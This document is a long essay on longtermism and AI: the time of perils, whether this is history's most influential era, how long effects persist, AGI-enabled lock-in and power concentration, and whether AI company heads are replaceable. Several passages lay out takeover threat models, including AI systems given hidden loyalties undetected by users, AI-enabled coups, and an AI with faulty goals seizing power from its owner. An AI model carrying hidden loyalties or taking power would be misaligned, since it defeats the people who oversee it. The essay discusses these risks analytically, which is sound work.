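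In the model, faster growth can lower total risk, because a fast-growing society spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and becomes rich enough for safety sooner. Jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth for ever would make catastrophe certain, because the hazard would stay constant indefinitely. In a newer version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

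This does not show that AI companies should hurry, because the clearest results concern background risk and assume that all technologies advance together. Speeding up AI but not safety research could increase the risk. If the danger comes from introducing new technologies, and each introduction carries a fixed risk, going faster does not change the total. It can increase the total if introducing several technologies at once is more dangerous than introducing them in sequence.

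Thorstad raised several objections to an earlier version of the model, written by Aschenbrenner alone. In that version, consumption caused the danger, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which better technology directly raises the hazard, is robust to his criticism. Thorstad also pointed out that safety technology can be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids could also send one towards the Earth, and Ord himself opposes developing one for that reason.

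The most serious problem is the assumption that society chooses the best policy. In a forum discussion of the earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter quotes Carl Shulman's complaint that the paper treats existential risk as the result of one decision by the whole world. Shulman thinks rivalry, rather than a lack of wealth, keeps the risk high. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, but they think the policy would have to be very bad for a long time.

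Some evidence suggests that richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy cites the rising share of spending on health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. Health is the weaker example, because people who pay for medical care get most of the benefit themselves. A country that restrains its AI companies bears all the disadvantages but shares the benefit with everyone, including its rivals. Growth may make people want safety more without giving them any way to agree on it.

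### The most influential time in history

A stronger claim than the time of perils hypothesis is that nothing people do later will matter as much as what they do now. Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He asserted this in passing, with almost no argument.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the answer is probably no, at least if "we" means people alive today. He measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a fixed amount of money then instead of investing it for later. A time full of decisive events may not be influential in this sense if nobody understands the events well enough to change them.

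His first argument is that, before looking at any evidence, we should treat ourselves as random members of the human race, past and future. If 100 trillion people are still to live, our chance of being among the million most influential is about 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about ten million times more likely to appear if we are in that group than if we are not. By comparison, a barely significant result from a well-run medical trial provides a factor of about three.

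People are also bad at judging the importance of their own time. More than 2,000 years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the king of Qin to conquer his rivals, saying this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". MacAskill thinks that someone who concludes they live at the most important moment ever has probably made a mistake in their reasoning.

His second argument is that later people will know more. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches and saw nothing wrong with slavery, and would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future. We may seem just as misguided to people in 2400. Later people would also have far more to spend, because an investment that earns 5% a year grows 17,000-fold in 200 years.

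Ord replied that the starting probability should be much higher, and proposed a *Jeffreys prior*, a standard statistical rule for choosing a probability before seeing any evidence. One way to apply it is to assume that a decisive event could happen in any century. After *n* centuries without one, the chance of it happening in the next century is 1/(2*n* + 2). That is about 1 in 200 if we count the roughly 100 centuries since farming began, or about 1 in 4,000 if we count the 2,000 centuries our species has existed.

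MacAskill objects that the answer depends too much on where one starts counting, as those two figures show. He adds that the rule would have placed the most influential people in the past, and that nobody would use it to decide who is the funniest or most beautiful person in history. That last comparison is weak because a choice that settles the future for good can be made only once, so when people live affects whether they can make it, while it has no particular connection with how funny they are.

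The conclusion depends heavily on the starting probability. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a 2019 post that became the paper, MacAskill supposes that evidence as striking as ours would appear in about one ordinary century in a hundred. People living through the Reformation or the world wars would also have seen striking evidence. Such evidence multiplies the odds by about 100. It raises a probability of 1 in 100,000, the figure he used for centuries in that post, to about 1 in 1,000, and a probability of 1 in 200 to about one in three.

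MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual. Humanity still lives on one planet, where anyone can communicate with almost anyone else, and its economy is growing at a pace that cannot last. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He takes these facts to suggest that the most influential people may live within the next few thousand years, but they don't point to our century in particular. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, criticises both of MacAskill's arguments and finds his definition of influence ambiguous.

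### What recent AI progress changes

MacAskill and Ord had this exchange before the AI advances of the past six years. In 2020 MacAskill treated the idea that superintelligence would soon settle the whole future as an informal argument that few outsiders had examined, and he cited signs that economic growth was slowing. If Christiano is roughly right about how soon superintelligence could arrive, the decisive event will probably happen this decade, which removes much of the reason to expect a more influential time later. People may still be overrating their own era, though working AI systems are better evidence of its importance than a statesman's advice to his king.

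Thorstad has not become much more worried about AI. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would help an AI achieve many different goals, but denies that it would therefore try to take over the world. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people. To show that modern systems understand such limits, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

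A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act with real power, for the reason Häggström gave about safety tests. Thorstad makes a stronger argument when he says that existing examples of AI pursuing the wrong goal fall far short of what a takeover would require, and that many involve very simple systems. If he is right, the present may be less dangerous than the warnings of autumn 2026 suggest, and AI gives less reason to think this century is special.

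Someone who wants to protect the distant future has to choose between spending money now and saving it for wiser people to spend later. MacAskill's case for saving relies on centuries of compound interest. If the decisive choices come within ten years, $100 invested at 5% a year grows to at most $163 before they are made, and any money still unspent after that cannot influence them.

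## Whether today's decisions can still matter in thousands of years

Acting before the decisive choices have been made makes sense only if the results last, and often they don't. Mary I of England, for example, had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558 after five years on the throne, and within a year her half-sister, Elizabeth I, had outlawed the Mass and was penalising people who missed Anglican services. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill cites both queens as examples of how hard rulers try to suppress rival beliefs.

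### Why influence fades

A small act can have effects that never end. Delaying someone by a minute may change which children are born, and so who is alive in a thousand years. But nobody could say beforehand whether that will make the distant future better or worse. The influence we can predict fades with time, and only that influence gives anyone a reason to choose one action over another. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* quotes the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no rational person would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most".

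The evidence on forecasting mostly supports Moore. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts, their accuracy fell most of the way to chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tarsney knows of no checkable collection of forecasts covering more than a century. Societies may also be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences now grow into large ones later. Few people in history are known to have foreseen the effects of their actions even centuries ahead, apart perhaps from the founders of family fortunes.

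These findings are about forecasting events in general, and some effects are easier to predict than others. We can be confident that an extinct species will still be extinct in the year 5000, even if we can't forecast anything else about that year.

An action makes a lasting difference only if its result lasts and the situation it prevented would have lasted too. If a campaigner wins a law that nobody ever repeals, but another campaigner would have won the same law ten years later, the first campaigner's effect lasts only ten years.

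### How long an effect has to last

Tarsney represents both kinds of failure with a single yearly rate, *r*, at which later events cancel an effect, leaving the world as it would have been if nobody had acted. The chance that an effect survives for *t* years is e^(−*rt*), the formula that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for the survival of a species. An effect lasts 1/*r* years on average, which is 1,000 years if *r* is 0.1% and a million years if *r* is one in a million.

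Tarsney then asks how long an effect must last to be worth paying for. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, for which he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

To estimate what a million dollars could achieve, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney thinks this estimate is far too pessimistic, and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

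If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion healthy years of life annually, the benefit is roughly 2 × 10^−14 × 6 billion / *r*. If the rate *r* is one in a million, that is 120 healthy years, far fewer than the 10,000 from public health. In the other version of the model, people begin settling the stars in 1,000 years, travel at a tenth of the speed of light and support an average of 300 million people around each star.

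| Yearly chance that something cancels the effect | Average life of the effect | Healthy years gained if humanity stays on Earth | Healthy years gained if it settles space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.12 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 1.2 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 12 | 330 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 120 | 470 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 12,000 | 4.5 quadrillion |

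The last column grows so fast because the number of stars within reach increases with the cube of time. While people are spreading through our galaxy, an effect that lasts ten times as long reaches a thousand times as many stars and benefits people there for ten times as long. Reducing existential risk beats public health if the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year with space settlement, or about 1 in 83 million a year on Earth alone.

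The second limit depends on the pessimistic assumptions, which make it look almost impossible to meet. Tarsney also considers a case in which $1 million lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion and the solar system eventually supports a hundred times as much welfare as today. The limit then rises to 0.6% a year, which is 500,000 times higher. An effect with an average life of less than 200 years would be enough, provided it also lasts through the first 1,000 years.

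Averaging over the uncertainty favours the long term again. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle space and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that the rate is as low as one in a million. That combination alone adds about 470,000 healthy years to the expected benefit, 47 times what public health achieves. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds for anyone willing to act on average outcomes, however unlikely the best ones are. For others, the case may depend too heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous value, a weakness Greaves and MacAskill also acknowledge. Tarsney suspects we should plan thousands or millions of years ahead, not billions or trillions.

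His calculation applies to reducing existential risk, whose effects are probably the least likely to be cancelled over time. It gives no reason to expect ordinary reforms to matter that long.

### Why extinction is the clearest exception

Opponents can repeal a reform that passes, and supporters can try again if it fails. After extinction, no one could reverse the outcome or try again to prevent it, so Tarsney expects efforts to prevent extinction to have more lasting effects than efforts to improve institutions or values.

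But if the time of perils hypothesis is wrong, preventing extinction today only postpones it, as Ben Millwood points out in a discussion of Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*. Millwood adds that whatever makes humanity safe, such as settling many stars, might make its ideas and social structures just as durable.

Another species could also take our place. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill guesses that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while the Earth remains habitable. If none did, he puts the chance of aliens eventually settling this part of the universe at about 50%. If both chances were 50%, human extinction would have a 25% chance of leaving our region permanently empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than if nothing could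 replace us, assuming the replacements were as good as we are.

These are guesses about events that nobody has observed. Biologists know of only one species that has developed advanced technology, and according to a study Tarsney cites, plausible estimates of how often alien civilisations arise differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. Replacement would probably take millions of years, so it matters little over the next few thousand.

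An AI that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own, so the future would not be empty. MacAskill infers that anyone who thinks an AI takeover would be bad for the distant future must believe that a future run by people would be better than one run by AIs. They therefore accept that an event this century could predictably affect how good the distant future is, not only whether anyone lives in it, so they cannot consistently rule out such effects from other events, such as one country's permanent dominance.

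### How a lock-in could work

Lock-in would be another exception to fading. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. On this definition, society can keep changing after a lock-in. A dictatorship might replace its laws every decade, but its founding could still have permanently settled who benefits from them.

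Governments have always had trouble binding their successors. Leaders die, officials reinterpret their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. As MacAskill's Forethought essay explains their argument, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think advanced AI could remove these weaknesses through several steps:

- A government writes down the rules it wants to preserve and trains an AGI to understand and enforce them.
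- It puts the AGI in charge, or makes all police and military machines obey the rules and consult the AGI when a case is unclear.
- It stores exact copies of the AGI in many places, so that no fire, war or earthquake can destroy them all.
- It regularly restarts an original copy to check whether the AIs now in service still have their original goals.
- It watches for anyone trying to build machines that would not obey the rules.

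MacAskill compares the restarted copy to calling up the ghosts of the American founders James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the Constitution. Judges now have to work that out from old documents. One country could use the arrangement at home, or two could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's machines would do, so it would not require a world government.

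Copying is the least speculative part of this plan. Computers already copy files exactly, and engineers can detect and repair damage by comparing several copies. By contrast, a scribe copying a law by hand introduces errors, and a teacher can never be sure what a pupil will believe in thirty years. It is much less certain that engineers can build an AI that keeps pursuing a complicated goal as circumstances change.

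MacAskill adds other ways change could slow down. A government might design AI citizens that want to obey it, so it would not need to watch or suppress anyone. People might alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable. Inventions might eventually run out, ending one of the main causes of upheaval. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely.

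He uses a roulette wheel to explain why a turbulent past does not guarantee a turbulent future. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in a slot. The comparison shows that history could settle down, but it is not evidence that it will, because people build roulette wheels so that the ball stops.

A lock-in need not be permanent from the start. MacAskill imagines a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity". The government would pass 1,000 years in its seventh term and a million years in its seventeenth. If it had a 95% chance of surviving each term, it would have a 70% chance of completing seven terms and a 42% chance of completing seventeen.

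Even those odds require extraordinary stability. The seventeenth term would last about 655,000 years, so a 95% chance of completing it means a yearly chance of failure of roughly 1 in 13 million. If the chance of failure stayed at 5% a term, the government would still eventually fall. To avoid that, it would have to make each term safer than the one before, even though each is longer.

MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be, a measure of how widely the possibilities differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In the discussion of Hutchinson's post, he gave a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 that stops life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation,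 and a somewhat lower chance of an event whose effects are predictable.

MacAskill counts AIs and later species from Earth as life that could spread, so the figure of under 1% is not an estimate of the risk of human extinction. None of these numbers comes from a model or a record of past cases, and he says he is not confident the events he describes will occur.

### Death as a limit on power

Mary's policy collapsed because she died and her successor disagreed with her. Death has always limited how long one person can impose their will, but the system they leave behind can outlast them. Stalin died in 1953, and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced him within three years, yet the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union until 1991.

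MacAskill uses Stalin to show how AI could remove this limit. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and given every important post in the party, the police and the army to a copy of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever without outside interference.

That may overestimate how well copies of Stalin would get along. They would start with the same aims, including the wish to be in charge, and each would be as suspicious as the original. An AI that wanted to carry out Stalin's orders and didn't want power for itself would be a more dependable successor than a perfect copy of him. Building one would require controlling an AI's goals, which is harder than making an AI resemble Stalin.

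Medicine alone would extend one person's rule much less than copying would. Even if nobody aged, people would still die in accidents and from violence. Bostrom assumes an average life of 1,400 years after a successful launch of superintelligence, and at that average a person would have roughly one chance in a thousand of reaching 10,000. Rulers are also more likely than most people to be murdered. Life extension could therefore keep one person in power for centuries, but ruling for many thousands of years would require digital minds, AI enforcement or successors with the same aims.

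Elon Musk raised the social side of this problem at Davos when he worried about very long lives. "There is some benefit to death", he said, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, because without it society might end up with "things just getting kind of locked in place". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk had earlier said there would be no change at the top "because leadership never dies".

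Musk offered no evidence, and the dull, rigid society he described would be milder than a permanent dictatorship, but it could arise without anyone seizing power. MacAskill describes a similar danger, citing a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck that science advances one funeral at a time. If moral views also improve mainly because new generations replace old ones, a society of very long-lived people might keep its mistakes. Terms of office, retirement rules and inheritance taxes could replace some of the turnover that death now provides, but the people already in power would have to accept them.

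Life extension would also make lock-in matter under the lifetime standard. Someone with 40 years left might hope to outlive a bad regime or expect to escape the worst of it, but someone with 1,400 years left could spend nearly all of them under rulers who never die. The medicine that makes an early launch of superintelligence attractive to people alive today would also give them a selfish reason to care who is in power centuries from now.

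### What could undo a lock-in

Rivals have always been one of the main threats to entrenched rulers. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. Hutchinson points out that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that advanced AI would bring an unusually rapid series of inventions. A regime would therefore have to establish itself when its defences were most likely to become obsolete.

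MacAskill replies that this period would end once society had discovered nearly everything it could. But nobody knows how many discoveries remain. A physicist in 1890 could not have named nuclear weapons as a threat to a stable government. A regime could wrongly believe it had reached the end of discovery, and a single unexpected weapon might then bring it down.

The same uncertainty applies to space settlement. One commenter on Hutchinson's post argued that the values of the first missions to other galaxies would probably be locked in. Hutchinson answered that later spacecraft might be faster and overtake them. Launching first is an advantage only if nobody can overtake the first ship or dislodge its settlers afterwards.

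An AI that enforced a constitution for thousands of years would have to learn in order to deal with situations its makers never imagined, and learning could change its goals. An original copy of the AI could check for such changes, but it would know nothing about the intervening centuries and might misunderstand what it was checking. If the government never let its AI learn, the AI's goals would be safer but its decisions would get worse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's proposal reduces this problem but doesn't prove that it can be solved.

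The plan also assumes that engineers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend. Many of the people warning about extinction say engineers cannot yet do this. A dictator who trusted a faulty AI with the army might lose power to it. This should not reassure anyone else, because the AI's own goals could then last instead of the dictator's.

A ruler who lives for a thousand years may come to want different things. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could reflect, change course or give up power, though he thinks careful reflection is less likely when nobody dares to disagree. Tarsney raises the related possibility of a civilisation surviving for millions of years while alternating between good and bad forms of government. Saving it would then have a lasting effect, but not clearly a good one. For its survival to be worth nothing on average, the good and bad periods would have to cancel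 out almost exactly, and he doubts that they would.

The best historical evidence for persistence covers too short a time to settle the matter. MacAskill's example is the American Constitution, which has preserved some of its framers' liberal values, in modified form, for nearly 240 years. He suggests that those values could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions around them. But the Constitution also protected slavery until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865, after a civil war, so not everything its framers wanted has survived. It is also a favourable example, since France has replaced its constitution more than ten times since adopting its first written one in 1791.

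Even without those problems, surviving 240 years is weak evidence that an institution will last thousands. An institution with a 0.1% yearly chance of collapse would last 1,000 years on average and have a 79% chance of surviving the first 240. One with a one-in-a-million yearly chance would last a million years on average and almost certainly survive the first 240. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be only 56% confident in the lower one after seeing an institution survive 240 years.

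### Which choices can wait

If today's choices might last, it matters which of them people have to make now. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that even if AI has the right goals, people can't leave all the remaining problems to it. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They think superintelligence could help with some of the decisions this would force on people, but that others would come too early for it to help, or depend on preparations that take too long.

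"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the time pressure with a thought experiment in which the last century happens ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer one Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers could speed up the analysis, but people would still need time to think, and parliaments and courts would still have their timetables.

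An agreement to share power is the clearest example of a step that cannot wait. While countries and companies don't know who will build superintelligence first, they have a reason to accept fair terms, because any of them could lose. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to start early on reforming slow institutions and on writing rules for digital minds and property in space, where the first decisions may become precedents.

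Technical questions can more often wait. If superintelligence can design a better vaccine or a cleaner power station in 2040, waiting does little harm except to the people who would have benefited sooner. Many moral questions can also wait, as long as nobody makes today's answers permanent.

Deciding early is also risky, because a bad rule could be locked in along with the good ones. People dividing up the stars now would know little about who might live there or what they would need. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calls the measures he proposes potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply. Governments that have to make rules early could give them an end date or make them easy to amend. Even a treaty enforced by AI could expire after twenty years, leaving people who know more to decide whether to renew it.

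## How much depends on a few powerful people

Whoever holds power when a twenty-year treaty expires decides whether to renew it. Some people who worry about AI think a handful of individuals will hold most of the power well before twenty years have passed, and that their choices over the next few years will determine most of the risk. If so, the judgement of perhaps a dozen people matters more to the next thousand years than anything voters or later generations can do.

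This claim assumes that individuals change outcomes and that the heads of AI companies are the individuals who do. Either assumption could be false. Even if individuals do change outcomes, a president might have far more influence than any chief executive. And a chief executive might run the most dangerous project in history but make little difference, because a rival would run the same project a few months later.

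A person's influence is the difference between the risk with them in charge and the risk with their likely replacement. If a company would launch superintelligence at a 20% risk of catastrophe under its present head and at 25% under the next one, the present head accounts for five percentage points, not 20. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the size of the risk depends heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and that building it is not like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He may well be right, but we would still need to work out how much responsibility belongs to the builders and how much to the societies. Pillay reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the people leading the technology carry "probably too much" responsibility.

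### The chance that a few people end up in control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

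Without those assumptions the number is smaller. Someone who gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and researchers a 60% chance of solving alignment if it does, should put the overall chance of rule by fewer than 25 people at about 11%. If the chance of solving alignment rose to 90%, AI would be less likely to escape human control, but the chance of rule by so few people would rise to about 17%, because an AI that does exactly what it is told is safer for the people giving the orders than for everyone else.

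Heads of government are involved in most of the 23%. In nonplus's estimate, the most likely routes are that a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or that an elected leader allies with one of the top AI companies. Routes involving the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8%, largely because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could use its power to stop it.

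These numbers are rough, as nonplus acknowledges. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around them are wide. Splitting a question into steps can expose a bad assumption, but it doesn't add evidence, and small changes in the steps' probabilities compound. If a route to power requires four things to happen, each with a 70% chance, it has a 24% chance of succeeding. At 60% each, it has a 13% chance, and few people could tell 60% from 70% by introspection. The numbers also depend on the cut-off of 25 people, since a world run by 500 people would not count.

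The ranking of governments above companies is easier to defend than the percentages, because anyone can check that governments have courts, police and armies and AI companies do not. But that advantage may not last. Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that every country's military will eventually depend completely on AI for protection against other countries' AI. A government might then need help from the company it was trying to restrain. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have so far stayed within a few months of one another, but thinks the leading company could gain unprecedented power if AI began to improve itself very quickly.

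### Coups that need few supporters

Even a dictator has always needed many people's cooperation to seize and run a country. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep offices running and workers have to turn up, and any of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy.

It describes three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside an AI company could give systems a hidden loyalty that later users, including an army, fail to detect. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. The people most likely to attempt a coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

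Scale makes this different from earlier technology. Forethought estimates that if AI uses computing power as efficiently as a human brain by 2030, an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so the company would have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate depends mostly on that efficiency assumption. The danger also requires governments and armies to hand important jobs over to AI, and today's systems are not capable enough for that.

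If a coup of this kind took place in the country that led the world in AI, the new rulers might dominate everyone else. They could also use AI to preserve their aims indefinitely, which is the lock-in that MacAskill fears.

Forethought's researchers think that precautions could make the risk very low. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person commands enough of it to take over. The researchers argue that even powerful people should want these rules now, while none of them knows who would win. A leader on the way to absolute power may be able to cancel the precautions. But some are hard for one person to remove, and a leader who never sees an opportunity may never try to take over.

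### Power that drifts upwards

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she imagined a future United States that still holds elections, but where biased AI systems run by technology companies help parties choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by offering better handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what everyone else believes.

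Hadshar's explanation starts with labour, which people can always withhold and nobody can confiscate as they can land or money. If AI does everything that people now do for pay, most people lose that bargaining power. The rich gain power, because money becomes much easier to turn into labour. A billionaire who wants another million employees today has to find, train and organise them, but with AI would only need to pay for more copies of the AI and the computers to run them. Hadshar also worries that the public will not notice in time, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately confuse them.

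She would not expect anything this extreme if AI stopped improving today. Power is unequal now but widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. For a few people to control everything, that distribution would have to change more than it did in the Industrial Revolution.

In Hadshar's story, finding better chief executives would do little to prevent the outcome. The people at the top would matter enormously once they were there, but they would have got there mainly through wealth, automation and confusion, not through any single decision. If one executive had declined to take part, the head of another company would have ended up in the same position.

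### What happens when a leader suddenly dies

The effect of leaders is difficult to measure because countries and companies do not choose or remove them at random. A president may lose office because of a recession, for instance, and the recovery that follows may have nothing to do with the successor. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy.

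Jones and Olken had suitable growth figures for 57 such deaths since the Second World War, and compared growth before and after each one. A new leader may be better or worse than the old one, so the average change would be small even if leaders mattered a great deal. They therefore tested whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction, and found that it did. They estimated that a leader who was better by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a good leader and an average one, raised growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which after ten years makes a country 16% richer than it would otherwise have been.

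The effect of leaders' deaths on growth came from autocracies. Mozambique's economy, for example, had been shrinking before President Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, and it grew under his successor. Jones and Olken could not detect any effect in democracies, so leaders seem to matter most where there are few limits on their power.

Their later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed, often by luck. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Chance in a single attempt could therefore affect a country's institutions, at least for some years.

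Both studies compare a leader with whoever came next, so they are unusually good evidence about whether people in high office are replaceable. But economic growth is not existential risk, and 57 deaths is a small sample, especially once split by type of government. Leaders in democracies may have an effect that is too small to detect in this sample.

There is similar evidence for companies. *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, found that profits at Danish companies fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people, a description that fits AI companies fairly well. Hospital stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects. Still, a company can do worse without its head while its industry carries on as before, because customers buy from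 competitors.

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that he was very hard to replace, but also that his power depended on his staff, who could have walked out on him instead of on the board. A chief executive whose employees were mostly AI systems would not face the risk of a walkout.

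### Whether someone else would do the same

The main argument against focusing on the heads of AI companies is that competition makes them replaceable. If one of them refused to build superintelligence, the company's investors, researchers and customers could move to a rival, which would build the same system a few months later. Musk reasoned this way when he decided that AI was "happening whether I do it or not".

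A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), discussing Amodei's latest essay, put rough numbers on the dilemma. If the head of a company thinks moving quickly has about an 80% chance of going well in that company's hands and 60% in anyone else's, stopping alone doubles the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%, as long as somebody else carries on.

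The answer changes if stopping might persuade the others to slow down too. If a joint slowdown would reduce the risk to 5%, stopping is the better choice when it has more than a 57% chance of causing one. Few people would put the chance that high for a company acting alone today, but the decision still depends on how rivals would react, not only on who is most careful.

It also relies on each leader's opinion of their own company. If the heads of three companies each believe their own company is twice as safe as the other two, all three will race, and at least two of them will be wrong. Together they may create a danger that none of them would have chosen.

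Even if tech leaders are replaceable now, they may not be at the decisive moment. While companies are a few months apart, one leader's refusal to build the technology delays it by a few months. If AI then starts to improve itself, a small lead could become a large one, and the head of the leading company could make choices that nobody else could make. People who think individuals will be decisive usually have this moment in mind.

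Amodei answers the argument differently. He thinks a careful company can change what its competitors do, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, Amodei writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would give one company influence over systems it didn't build.

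That influence can also do harm. Amodei says Anthropic can influence others more if it is ahead, but admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's own standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't make up for the faster race. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei is far from replaceable, but his influence does more harm than good.

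### The calls for restraint in September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, which all the leading companies would have to agree to. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that Anthropic meant it. He thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

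By September, the heads of several AI companies were publicly asking for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. Within nine hours that day, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman said that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and hinted at a coordinated plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

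Their request for a common slowdown fits the replaceability argument, since people who could reduce the danger by themselves would have less need to ask everyone else to stop. But four fierce competitors changed their public position within a day, so what one of them says can evidently influence the others, at least in their public statements.

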